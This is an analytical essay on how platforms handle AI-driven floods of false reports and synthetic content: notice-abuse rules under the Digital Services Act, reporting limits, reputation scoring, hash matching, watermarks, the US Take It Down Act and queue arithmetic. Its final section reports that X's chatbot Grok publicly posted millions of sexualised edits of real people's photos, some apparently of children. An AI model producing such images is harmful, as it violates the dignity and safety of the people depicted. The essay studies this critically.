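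Reviewing every report would take more than four times as many reviewers. If a human review costs €0.50 and an AI-written report costs one cent, the false reports would cost the platform €20,000 a day to review and the attacker €400 a day to produce.

The effect of false reports depends on how many posts they target. If all 40,000 concern the same 400 posts, a platform that merges reports of one post gets 400 extra cases, which its reviewers can easily handle. Mass reporting of a few critics therefore adds little to the queue, but it can still seriously harm the critics. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove a lawful post in 2% of cases, and the platform reviews it again after every new report. After 100 independent reviews, the chance that the post has been removed is 87%. The platform can prevent this by keeping the first decision in force unless a report adds new evidence. It then has to check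 that the evidence is real, because AI can generate a new screenshot for each report.

A flood of false reports meant to paralyse reviewers has to cover many different items. A model can help if it examines the reported post and ignores the text of the report, because a well-written explanation then doesn't help someone who reports a harmless holiday photo as terrorism. Suppose such a model rejects 90% of the false reports and mistakenly rejects 5% of the honest ones. This leaves 13,500 reports, 3,800 of them correct. Reviewers who pick 12,000 at random then find about 3,380 violations. The filter also rejects 200 correct reports a day, so it makes sense to switch it on only when the queue exceeds what reviewers can read.

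The filter is weakest when a post doesn't show whether it breaks the law. Software can't determine whether the person in an intimate picture consented, who owns a song, or whether an accusation against a businessman is true. Dishonest reporters therefore have good reason to choose these categories. Intimate images are the hardest case, because a platform that required proof from everyone would also require it from real victims.

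### Suspending people who send false notices

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to stop processing notices, or complaints against moderation decisions, from people or organisations that frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the sender first and may suspend processing only for a reasonable period. It must consider how many unfounded submissions the sender made, what share of their submissions these were, how serious the misuse was and, where it can tell, what the sender intended. Trusted flaggers have a separate procedure, in which their national regulator decides.

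These conditions protect honest people well. According to the Act's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can see that it is baseless without any detailed analysis. If a platform keeps rejecting a Slovak user's correct reports, that user shouldn't lose the right to send more, because the reports aren't obviously baseless. The same standard protects skilful liars, because a layperson couldn't tell at a glance that a fluent notice with a forged screenshot and a plausible legal argument was false.

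Suspension is also slow when reviewers are overwhelmed. In the example, they read 24% of all reports, so if the platform suspends an account after finding ten clearly baseless ones, the account can send about 42 before it is suspended. The attacker would need nearly 1,000 new accounts a day to keep up the flood. That is an obstacle if the platform makes it hard to open accounts, but Article 16 lets people send notices without one. The platform would then have to recognise the sender by an email address, which can be replaced for free.

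Article 23 covers only legal notices and complaints about decisions. Most user reports are made under a platform's own terms, and platforms can set their own rules for these. That gives platforms more freedom to act quickly against abuse, but it gives users less protection against an unfair ban.

### Limiting how many reports one person can send

Google's opponents in the T-shirt case sent notices against about 1,800 addresses per account. A limit of 20 reports a day per account would have stretched their work over three months, during which someone might have noticed the pattern. In the flood example, the same limit would allow an attacker with 500 accounts to send only 10,000 false reports a day instead of 40,000. If no honest user reached the limit, 20% of reports would be correct and reviewers would find 2,400 violations.

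Some honest users would reach a limit on the number of reports they can file. Debunk.org reported more than 26,000 fraudulent pages in nine months, and a woman who finds her face in a fake video may find 50 copies of it the same evening. Meta's limit of 20 links per notice already takes up a good deal of trusted flaggers' time.

The curl team uses a different kind of limit for proposed changes to its code. Since October, each contributor can have only two open at once, whether or not they used AI. The same limit on user reports would barely affect people who report one post a month, and the faster reviewers worked, the more everyone else could report. During a flood of reports, however, decisions would take longer, and honest people who had reached the limit couldn't report anything else until one of their earlier reports was decided. A platform could exempt reports of threats and intimate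 images, but attackers would then use those categories.

### Asking for identity or money

YouTube's figures suggest that it helps to know who is reporting. Its reviewers found almost no abuse in the Enterprise Webform, whose users the company knows. But YouTube gives such tools to companies with many works to protect, which probably have less reason to lie than an anonymous stranger. Requiring the general public to identify themselves wouldn't make them equally careful.

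Identity checks discourage honest reporters too. Das NETTZ found that the legal wording alone frightened some people away from reporting. People who report a criminal gang, an employer or a violent former partner have more reason to be afraid. The Act allows a platform to reveal a reporter's identity to the person who posted the item only when strictly necessary. A platform could also verify a phone number or an older account without asking for a name. This would stop someone who invents thousands of senders, but not a government office with hundreds of employees.

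A deposit would make floods of false reports expensive. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested that people pay $10 for each bug report and get $20 back if it is correct. Somebody who is right half the time would break even. At curl's normal rate of one valid report in six, a typical reporter would lose nearly $7 per report on average, so only very confident people would take part.

On a platform, a €1 deposit would cost the attacker in the example up to €40,000 a day. It would also cost honest users €6,000 a day, because 60% of their reports are wrong. Some would lose money even though their reports were right. HateAid, for example, would have forfeited more than half of its deposits on the posts its lawyers had checked. Many users already consider reporting pointless, and few of them would pay to do it. A deposit on legal notices would also be hard to reconcile with the Act, which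 requires the procedure to be easy to use. Charging might be defensible for companies that choose to use a bulk reporting service, because they send notices for commercial reasons and can budget for the cost.

### Reputation and coordination

A platform that scores reporters by their record can put established reporters first during a flood of reports. Suppose established reporters send 6,000 of the 10,000 honest reports, including 2,700 of the 4,000 correct ones. Reviewers spend half their day on these and find all 2,700 violations. They then have time for 6,000 of the other 44,000 reports and find about 180 of the 1,300 correct ones from newcomers. In total they find about 2,880 violations, three times as many as with random review. But a newcomer's report has only a 14% chance of reaching a reviewer that day, and many victims are newcomers.

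An attacker can also build a good reputation before filing false reports. Accounts that correctly report obvious spam for a few months earn a record like that of Anna, the careful reporter in the earlier example, and AI makes this easy to automate. Three such accounts then report a critic's post together. If the platform treats them as independent, each adds 2.30 points to a starting score of −2. The total is 4.9 points, or odds of about 80,000 to one that the post breaks the rules, and software would probably remove it without human review. If the platform recognised that the accounts belong together and counted them once, the odds would be two to one and a person would look at the post.

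A platform can limit this damage by capping how much all reports together can add to a score, letting old successes lose weight over time, and requiring human review before it restricts journalists or closes accounts, whatever the score. Separate scores for each subject help against attackers as well as against bias. Attackers also have to do useful work on spam to earn their scores, a benefit that few other defences give the platform.

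A platform can look for linked accounts by comparing when they were opened, what they report and when they report it. AI has made the traditional clue of identical wording nearly useless, but these other clues are harder to disguise. OpenAI, for example, found five Bluesky accounts impersonating Hui Bo that had all appeared on the same day in December 2024. Platforms have far more data than outside investigators, including which accounts share a device or network.

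Genuine reports can look much like coordinated false ones. When someone posts a video of a shooting, thousands of people may report it within minutes, some from accounts opened that day. An association that asks its members to report an antisemitic post also produces a coordinated wave, and the post may well be illegal. A platform that discards suspicious groups of reports would ignore all of these people. It should merge each group into one case and review it once, so that people reporting in good faith still get a decision and sending more false reports brings no advantage.

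### Flooding a trusted flagger

Platform reviewers read trusted flaggers' notices first, which protects those notices from a flood of reports on the platform. But many trusted flaggers take reports from the public, and attackers can flood these organisations too. Point de Contact already left about 42,600 reports unprocessed in 2025. Each of its lawyers handles about 20,000 a year, so one lawyer would need two years to process a single day's flood from the example. A helpline is even more vulnerable. One e-Enfance employee can handle about 1,300 cases a year, and a language model could write that many believable stories from invented victims in an afternoon.

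When a trusted flagger receives large numbers of false reports, checking every report leaves real victims waiting for months. But if it forwards reports unchecked, false notices reach the platform with priority, and the organisation may lose its status. Partner hotlines, schools and victims already in contact with staff can use a separate channel, so that reports from the most reliable sources aren't delayed. Telephone calls used to be hard to fake in large numbers, but AI-generated voices are making them a weaker safeguard.

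Unlike platforms, trusted flaggers have no duty under the Act to answer everyone who contacts them, so they can close a public form for a few days, ask for a phone number or accept only certain kinds of case. People who can't get through can still use the platform's own form, but their notices go into the ordinary queue.

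## Making one report cover many copies

A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself should have to report it only once, even if other people have posted 50 copies. After a reviewer upholds her report, software can look for the other copies. How many it finds depends on how much people have altered the picture and how many legitimate pictures the platform is willing to catch by mistake.

### Exact and altered copies

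The simplest form of hash matching uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from every byte of a file. Identical files always give the same string and different files practically never do, so a platform can usually remove exact matches without a second review, unless the context changes the meaning, as in a news report about a scam. But changing a single pixel changes the whole string, so an exact hash misses any copy that someone has cropped, captioned or screenshotted.

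A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training AI, used one common method to remove duplicates:

1. Software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. It breaks the result down into patterns of light and dark, and keeps the 64 broadest patterns.
3. It writes a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.

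Two pictures are probably copies if their 64-digit hashes differ in only a few positions. The number of differing positions is called the distance, and the platform chooses the largest distance that counts as a match. Mild compression, resizing and small overlays barely change the hash, but flips, crops and colour shifts change it much more.

If the hashes of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would typically differ in about 32 positions and almost never in fewer than two. Real pictures are less varied, and the hash can discard the detail that would distinguish them. *MONET* shows groups of unrelated images whose hashes differ in only one position, including a bee, a bird and a coffee mug, each on a plain background.

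A platform must choose how similar two hashes have to be to count as a match. A looser limit misses fewer altered copies but produces more false matches. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested PDQ, a 256-bit perceptual hash from Meta. At a strict setting, it found 49.5% of altered copies and wrongly matched 1.0% of unrelated pictures. A looser setting, which also checked the pictures' geometry, found 55.9% and wrongly matched 9.6%. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures a day, of which 1,000 are altered copies of pictures it has already removed. At these rates, if the rest are unrelated, the strict setting would find 495 copies and wrongly match about 10,000 pictures a day, while the looser one would find 559 and wrongly match about 96,000.

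| Setting | Altered copies found | Altered copies missed | Innocent pictures matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 495 | 505 | 9,990 |
| Looser | 559 | 441 | 95,904 |

The looser setting finds 64 more copies but also wrongly matches about 86,000 more pictures. Even at the strict setting, only one match in 21 is correct, so the platform would need a second check before removing anything.

False matches also increase as the list grows, because software compares each upload with every hash on it. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that a service with millions of files needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower. With 2.8 million hashes on the list, a rate of one in ten million would still produce about one false match for every four uploads, so the service would need a much lower rate.

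Similarity search can find copies that perceptual hashes miss. An AI model turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers, and software retrieves the pictures whose numbers are closest. At a rate of one false match in ten million comparisons, the best copy-detection models, trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use, found 75.5% of altered images, while the best model with a permissive licence found 65.0%. Most of the false matches came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue.

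General-purpose models recognise what a picture shows, so they can match two different photographs of the same thing. A search for copies of a reported nude picture could therefore return a picture of someone else in a similar pose, so it makes sense to have a person check these matches. Matching also repeats the first reviewer's mistakes on every copy it finds. If an appeal shows that a picture was lawful, the platform has to delete its hash and restore every copy.

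### Fresh variants

These methods all look for something that someone has already judged. A new output of a generative model has no earlier copy, so its hash is not on any list.

Suppose people post 1,000 fake nude pictures of one woman, and the platform's software finds half of all copies. If all 1,000 posts show the same picture, one upheld report removes about 500 of them. If they show 200 different pictures, each posted five times, one upheld report removes the post she reported and about two of the four copies. She would still have to find and report the other 199 pictures.

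Similarity search may catch some variants, for example when somebody makes 20 fakes from one holiday photograph of a woman and keeps the pose and background. It probably won't link fakes that show her in different scenes. Searching for her face would find more of them, but the platform would have to scan the faces in everybody's pictures, and the results would include her ordinary photographs too.

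Text is even easier to vary, since a language model can reword a scam message for each recipient at almost no cost. But fraudsters still have to give victims some way to pay or get in touch, and they change a phone number or web address less readily than a sentence.

### The account, the advertiser and the tool

After confirming one scam advert, a platform can check the advertiser's other adverts, the payment card used to buy them and the websites they link to. These checks work against new variants because they don't depend on what the adverts look like. Pausing the adverts while contacting the account's owner stops the scam as quickly as closing the account, and does less damage if fraudsters have hijacked it.

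Governments can also act against the tools that make the content. The EU's recent ban is clearly aimed at "nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Such a ban is hard to write without also covering general image software. When EU lawmakers agreed on theirs in May, the law firm Simmons & Simmons noted that its exact scope was unclear (*Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act*). Minnesota has passed a ban too, and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in July to block it. Masnick (2026), a Techdirt writer with no sympathy for nudify apps or xAI, considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

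Evidence on whether such measures reduce the supply is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared activity across forums and found that the trade survived new laws and site closures. One website in the study ignored removal requests and had no procedure for making them, while another generally complied. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful. It found that platforms can disrupt the online communities where people make these images, but only if providers coordinate. Users also compare laws. In August 2025, one 4chan user assured others that AI porn of celebrities was still legal in Britain.

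### Shared hash lists

A platform can match files that it has never reviewed if another organisation shares their hashes. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, runs one of the best-known hash lists. According to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, the charity's software automatically creates a hash once an assessor has classified an image as criminal. The list covers more than 2.8 million images, according to IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers*.

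In July 2025 the IWF began testing Image Intercept, a free service that helps smaller companies check uploads for known abuse images. By the end of the year it had processed more than 12.5 million images and videos and found over 16,000 matches, according to the IWF's *How We Work With Companies*. That is about one match per 780 files, so people evidently still repost known images often enough to make matching worthwhile.

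UK law treats an AI-generated abuse image as a photograph if nobody could tell it from one, and the IWF adds such images to the same list. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counted 4,586 realistic ones in 2025, few compared with the 2.8 million hashes collected over many years. But children are reporting more suspected fakes. Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. The IWF acted on 221 of these reports involving suspected faked images in 2025 and on 268 in the first half of 2026, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures include images that somebody may have edited without AI.

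In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a service called Take It Down for people whose intimate images date from before they turned 18. The service is separate from the law of the same name, as NCMEC points out in *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*. NCMEC and the IWF also share hashes with each other.

Adults can use StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs. The victim selects a picture on their own device, and the device calculates the hash, so the picture never leaves it. Partners including Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and OnlyFans use the hashes to block uploads, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). Google was then preparing to use them in its search engine. StopNCII has been used to protect 2 million images, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used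 to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*.

Hashing works the same way on generated pictures as on photographs, but deepfake victims can't use it as early. Someone whose former partner threatens to publish a real picture may have a copy, and can hash it before anyone posts it. A deepfake victim can't hash the fake until someone has made it and the victim has found it.

Platforms can also trust some lists more than others. An IWF assessor has looked at every image on the charity's list, so a platform can reasonably act on a match automatically. Nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures, which protects victims but would also let somebody submit the hash of a lawful news photograph. The first time a StopNCII hash matches an upload, a reviewer should therefore look at the upload.

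### The US Take It Down Act

Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), platforms in the United States must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, or from somebody authorised to act for them. The request must be in writing and contain:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that somebody published it without their consent;
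- contact details.

The law covers websites and apps that mainly carry their users' content, and excludes email and internet access providers. It applies to generated images as well as real ones, but defines a "digital forgery" as an image that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic one, so victims of crude fakes may find the law harder to use.

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". This goes further than the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a notice covers only the items it identifies. Read literally, "identical" covers only copies that an exact hash would find, so a cropped copy might not count. A new fake of the same woman would not be identical, so she would need to send another request. According to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), it is still unclear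 what counts as reasonable efforts.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. In its guidance, the FTC tells businesses to search for duplicates themselves, since victims don't have to report each one. It also suggests using hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, sharing the hashes with StopNCII and NCMEC, and giving each request a reference number.

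#### Enforcement so far

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The FTC (2026) began enforcement that day and opened a complaints website, having already written to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X. The next day it sent warning letters to a dozen nudify sites, saying it had reason to believe they were breaking the law, which isn't a formal finding.

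Platforms face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, but the FTC apparently hasn't yet brought a case against one. In late September the agency was still asking victims for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals because the criminal part of the Act took effect when it became law in May 2025. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The Act's maximum is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for one of a minor, so much of the sentence must come from other offences or multiple counts.

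#### False requests

The Take It Down Act's removal procedure has few safeguards against false requests. The platform doesn't have to tell the person who posted the image or let them object, and the Act sets no penalty for a false request. US copyright law at least provides for counter-notices and damages. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, if the circumstances made its publication look unlawful.

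Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that the fines give platforms a strong incentive to remove anything people report. If a request had a 10% chance of being valid and the FTC fined every wrong refusal, refusing would cost the platform about $5,300 on average, while removing the image would cost almost nothing. If the FTC fined only one wrong refusal in 10,000, the average cost would be 53 cents, about as much as a human review. The strength of the incentive to remove too much therefore depends on enforcement, and there has been little so far.

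Platforms could tell the poster about the removal and have a person review any appeal, keeping the picture offline until that person decides. The counter-notice from copyright law would be a poor remedy because an abusive former partner could use it to get a picture put back. A penalty for false requests would put honest victims at little risk if it required proof that the sender knew the claim was false.

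Reviewers can quickly reject a false request if it targets something other than a nude picture, such as an article about a politician. Consent is harder to judge, so people who publish lawful nude pictures, including adult performers and artists, are the most exposed to false requests.

### Provenance marks

A provenance mark is a watermark or signed metadata showing that AI made or altered a file. People are bad at spotting fakes, but software can read the mark without waiting for anyone to spot the fake or report it.

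Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of generative systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. This has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the amendments that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems left the substance of the transparency duties intact. Article 50 also requires disclosure of deepfakes, but it doesn't require platforms to read the marks or show them to users. The Digital Services Act does, however, list prominent labels for deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks.

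Under C2PA, the best-known standard for signed metadata, a file carries a record of its origin and edits that is tied to its exact bytes. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, re-encoding, resizing, taking a screenshot or uploading the file to a platform can strip the record or make it invalid. A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive some of these changes, but the generator has to add it, and people who run their own copy of an open-source model can leave it out.

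Watermark detectors also find marks in images that have none. The detectors for TrustMark, a family of watermarks, did so in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the specific message that a known generator embeds. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set its detectors to make mistakes on 1% of unmarked images, but on 500 new images the rates for five methods were between 1.7% and 3.4%.

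Suppose 10% of a million uploads carry a watermark and the detector finds them all. With a false positive rate of 3.4%, it would also label 30,600 other pictures as AI-generated, so nearly one label in four would be wrong. A photographer might reasonably object to a wrong label, but it does less harm than a wrong removal.

If a copy has lost its watermark, a platform can still look up its perceptual hash in a registry of generated files. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, a watermark, a hash or both identified 69% of altered image copies. But adding a watermark changed 62.0% of images so much that one standard perceptual hash, ISCC, no longer matched the original. A platform that watermarks uploads should therefore compare hashes before adding the watermark.

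Benchmarks like these imitate what platforms do to files. A regulator could test the platforms directly by uploading marked files, checking whether users see a label, then downloading the files to see whether the mark survived. Repeating the test every few months would be cheap and would catch a change in the upload software that had started deleting the marks.

### Deezer's upload detection

The French music streaming service Deezer identifies AI-generated music from the audio itself, whether or not the file carries a mark. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reported in July that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads on peak days. The October figure was about the same. Spending one minute on each track would take more than 200 staff working seven hours a day.

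Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, but people can still find and play them. This approach suits material that is mostly lawful. A musician whose song is wrongly labelled loses listeners, which is serious, but the song stays available while they object. If about as many human recordings as AI-generated ones arrive each day, and the detector wrongly labels a hypothetical one in 1,000 human recordings, roughly 90 musicians a day would have reason to complain.

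Deezer's detector recognises music from the most popular generators, including Suno and Udio. Deezer needs examples from other generators to add them reliably, so music from a new one could go undetected for a while. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that the software is getting better at recognising music from generators it hasn't seen.

Deezer flagged more than 13.4 million generated tracks in 2025 and classed up to 85% of their streams as fraudulent, meaning that somebody inflated the play counts to collect royalties. It excludes those streams from payments. Uploading a generated song isn't fraud, and human recordings can have fake listeners too. Knowing which tracks were generated helped Deezer decide where to look, but it had to examine the streams themselves to find the fraud.

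### Consent, fraud and legality

The same is true of most reports about synthetic content. Publishing a real nude photograph of a former partner is abuse even if the photograph carries perfect metadata from the camera. A generated picture of an adult may be lawful if she agreed to it, but it would carry the same mark if she hadn't.

Reviewers can't judge a post only by whether it was made with AI. Many honest companies use AI in their adverts, and some scammers put a false caption on genuine footage of a politician. A fake investment advert is still a scam if it carries an AI label, while a labelled deepfake can be lawful satire. Reviewers also have to find out whether the company exists, what the country's law allows and what the post claims.

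A missing mark proves even less, because the file may have lost it before reaching the platform. If platforms treated unmarked pictures as genuine, people who remove marks would gain the most.

Marks are most useful when the rule is about AI. In the Appeals Centre's case about the faked newsreader, a watermark that survived the upload could have settled much of the dispute before anyone reported the video.

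## Calculating whether reports can keep pace

Matching software and provenance marks can deal with some copies before anyone reports them, but somebody still has to notice a fresh fake or a new scam, report it and judge it. Three short formulas give a rough idea of whether a platform's reviewers can handle those reports, and how much harm their decisions prevent:

daily growth of the backlog = reported items that break the rules + reported items that don't − decisions per day

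waiting time in days = backlog ÷ decisions per day

share of harmful views prevented = share of harmful items reported × chance of a right decision × share of views still to come

The first formula counts items, not reports, so the platform has to merge duplicates before using it. A correct report that doesn't give enough information to find the item belongs with false reports, because it uses up a decision without removing anything. The second formula assumes that reviewers take the oldest case first.

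Suppose users report 20% of the harmful items that software missed, reviewers decide 80% of those cases correctly, and half of each item's views are still to come when they decide. The reports then prevent 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8% of the missed items' views. If views halve every day and the decision comes two hours after posting, 94% of the views are still to come, and the reports prevent about 15%. Even an instant decision would prevent only 16%, because users don't report 80% of the items and reviewers wrongly leave up a fifth of the rest.

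These inputs are illustrative, and 80% is probably too high for difficult content. Platforms removed 47% of the posts that HateAid's lawyers had checked and reported in 2025. At 47% instead of 80%, even instant decisions would prevent only about 9%.

Raising the reporting rate can help as much as deciding faster. If users reported 40% of harmful items instead of 20%, a platform that took a full day to decide would prevent 16%, the same as one that decided instantly with a 20% reporting rate.

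### How quickly attention fades

The third factor depends on how long a post keeps getting views. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours, and again after a day. The typical tweet collected half of its first day's views within 79.5 minutes. In a larger sample, views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting.

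Most tweets get very few views. The median tweet in the larger sample had seven after half an hour. Popular posts may keep gaining views for longer. Between the first and third day, views of about 5% of tweets grew by more than 50%. Pfeffer and colleagues called their analysis preliminary because Twitter had only just begun to share view counts.

Facebook posts draw engagement for somewhat longer. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (2025), Edelson, Kovba and colleagues followed public posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The study covered 2.6 million posts from 17,504 pages in the summer of 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). A post typically took three hours to collect half of its likes, shares and comments, and 83.5% of this engagement came within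 48 hours.

The table shows how much harmful viewing a platform prevents at different delays if views halve at regular intervals, users report 20% of harmful items and reviewers decide 80% of cases correctly. The delay starts when the item is posted.

| Time in which views halve | Decision after 2 hours | After 12 hours | After 1 day | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes (typical tweet) | 5.7% | under 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
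| 3 hours (typical Facebook post) | 10.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 1 day | 15.1% | 11.3% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 week (a video people find by searching) | 15.9% | 15.2% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

Real attention doesn't fade this evenly. With a steady three-hour half-life, a Facebook post would get practically all its engagement within 48 hours, but in the study about a sixth came later. The table therefore understates how much engagement late decisions on Facebook can still prevent.

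Edelson and colleagues measured how much engagement removals prevent in practice. They built a model that predicts a post's future engagement and compared its predictions with the engagement that removed posts had collected. Removals prevented only 24% to 30% of the predicted engagement. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), found that Facebook removed posts after a median of 21 hours in an ordinary period, which prevented 21.2% of predicted engagement.

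Either result can replace the third factor in the formula. If users report 20% of harmful items and reviewers decide 80% of those reports correctly, the reports prevent between 3% and 5% of the harmful engagement. The range is only a rough guide, because most of the removed posts in the 2025 study were spam and neither study measured removals that followed reports separately.

Much of the delay between posting and removal comes before anyone reports the item. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the EU's public database to calculate this delay for 2024, counting only content that platforms had classed as illegal. The expected delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Yet most platforms report a median response time of less than 24 hours after a notice.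 Platforms class less than 1% of the content they restrict as illegal, so these delays may not be typical of other removals.

An item also collects views before anyone reports it. Suppose 1,000 people see a fake, and each has a one in 4,500 chance of reporting it. The chance that anyone reports it is then 20%. If only one person does, that person is as likely to be the last viewer as the first, so on average about half of the views have already happened. Even if the platform decides instantly, it prevents about 8% of views. Preventing the 15% in the earlier example requires someone to report the item almost as soon as it appears.

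Truong and colleagues also simulated illegal posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Their model eventually removes every illegal post, so its results correspond to the third factor alone. Removal cut views of illegal posts by about 60% when it took a day on average. The simple formula gives 59% if views halve every day and removal times vary randomly around the same average.

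When removal is faster, with an average delay of nine hours, the formula gives 79% and the simulation at least 95%, probably because removing a post early also stops people from sharing it. The formula therefore underestimates the benefit of quick decisions about posts that spread from person to person.

Faster decisions also have a drawback. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with short removal deadlines, partly because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge to rule. Truong and colleagues suggest immediately removing only obvious cases and reducing the visibility of the others until a reviewer has decided.

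To test that suggestion in the model, suppose the platform halves a post's visibility as soon as a report arrives and decides a day later, with views halving every day. Reports then prevent 13% of harmful views instead of 8%. But every harmless post that someone reports loses a quarter of its views, which helps people who send false reports. This approach would make more sense for scams than for political posts.

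### Ten times the content

Suppose software misses 5,000 harmful items a day, each of which would get 1,000 views. Users report 1,000 of these items, along with 1,500 harmless ones. Reviewers can make 3,000 decisions a day, so there is no backlog, and they decide each case within two hours of posting.

If all content increases tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, they receive 25,000 cases a day and decide 3,000, so the backlog grows by 22,000 a day. A report that arrives at the end of the first day waits more than a week, and by then the item has already received more than 99% of its views. If content returned to normal the next morning, reviewers could decide 500 more cases a day than they receive, so clearing the backlog from that single day would take 44 days.

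| Situation | Cases per day | Decisions per day | Harmful views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal volume | 2,500 | 2,500 | 15% |
| Ten times the content, oldest report first, after one day | 25,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Ten times the content, newest report first | 25,000 | 3,000 | 1.8% |
| Ten times the content, enough reviewers or accurate software | 25,000 | 25,000 | 15% |
| Ten times the items, same total audience | about 2,600 | about 2,600 | 1.7% |

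Reviewing the newest reports first prevents far more harm than reviewing the oldest first, because reviewers don't spend time on posts that people have stopped viewing. But it leaves 22,000 people a day without an answer, which conflicts with a platform's duty to decide notices in time.

Ranking cases by the views still to come could do better than either. On the English-language Facebook pages that Edelson and colleagues studied, the top 1% of posts received 58% of all engagement. If harmful views were as concentrated, and a platform could predict them perfectly, its 3,000 decisions would prevent about 9% of them. Real predictions would be less accurate and prevent fewer, and threats and intimate pictures with small audiences would rank low.

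The same concentration means that the original formula underestimates how many harmful views reports can prevent when users mostly report popular items. If people report 20% of harmful items and those items receive 60% of harmful views, instant decisions could prevent up to 48% of all harmful views. The share of harmful views that fall on reported items is therefore a better measure, but outsiders almost never have the data to calculate it.

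Hiring more reviewers, or using software that decides as accurately, restores the 15% but not the original level of harm. Even if the platform keeps its queue empty, there are ten times as many harmful views, 42 million a day instead of 4.2 million.

In the last row of the table, the platform has ten times as many items, but its users have no more time to look at them. Each harmful item gets 100 views instead of 1,000, and its chance of being reported drops from 20% to about 2%. The reviewers have hardly any more work and no backlog, but the reports prevent almost nothing. A regulator that looks only at waiting times would conclude that the platform is coping.

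A flood of false reports lengthens the review queue, so reviewers remove harmful items later and prevent fewer views. The number of harmful items that people report stays the same.

### Grok on X

Something close to the tenfold example happened on X around New Year 2026. Users could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask X's chatbot, Grok, to alter it, for example by removing the person's clothes, and Grok's account posted the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

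Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 in the previous nine days. The *New York Times* journalists used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

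The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, made a higher estimate. It classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to 4.6 million images over eleven days, this gives about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample included so few, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 by chance alone.

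Neither estimate counts only illegal images. The CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear. It also didn't look at the requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok generated from scratch, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. All three organisations used different methods and found that a large part of Grok's output was sexualised, so the scale isn't in serious doubt.

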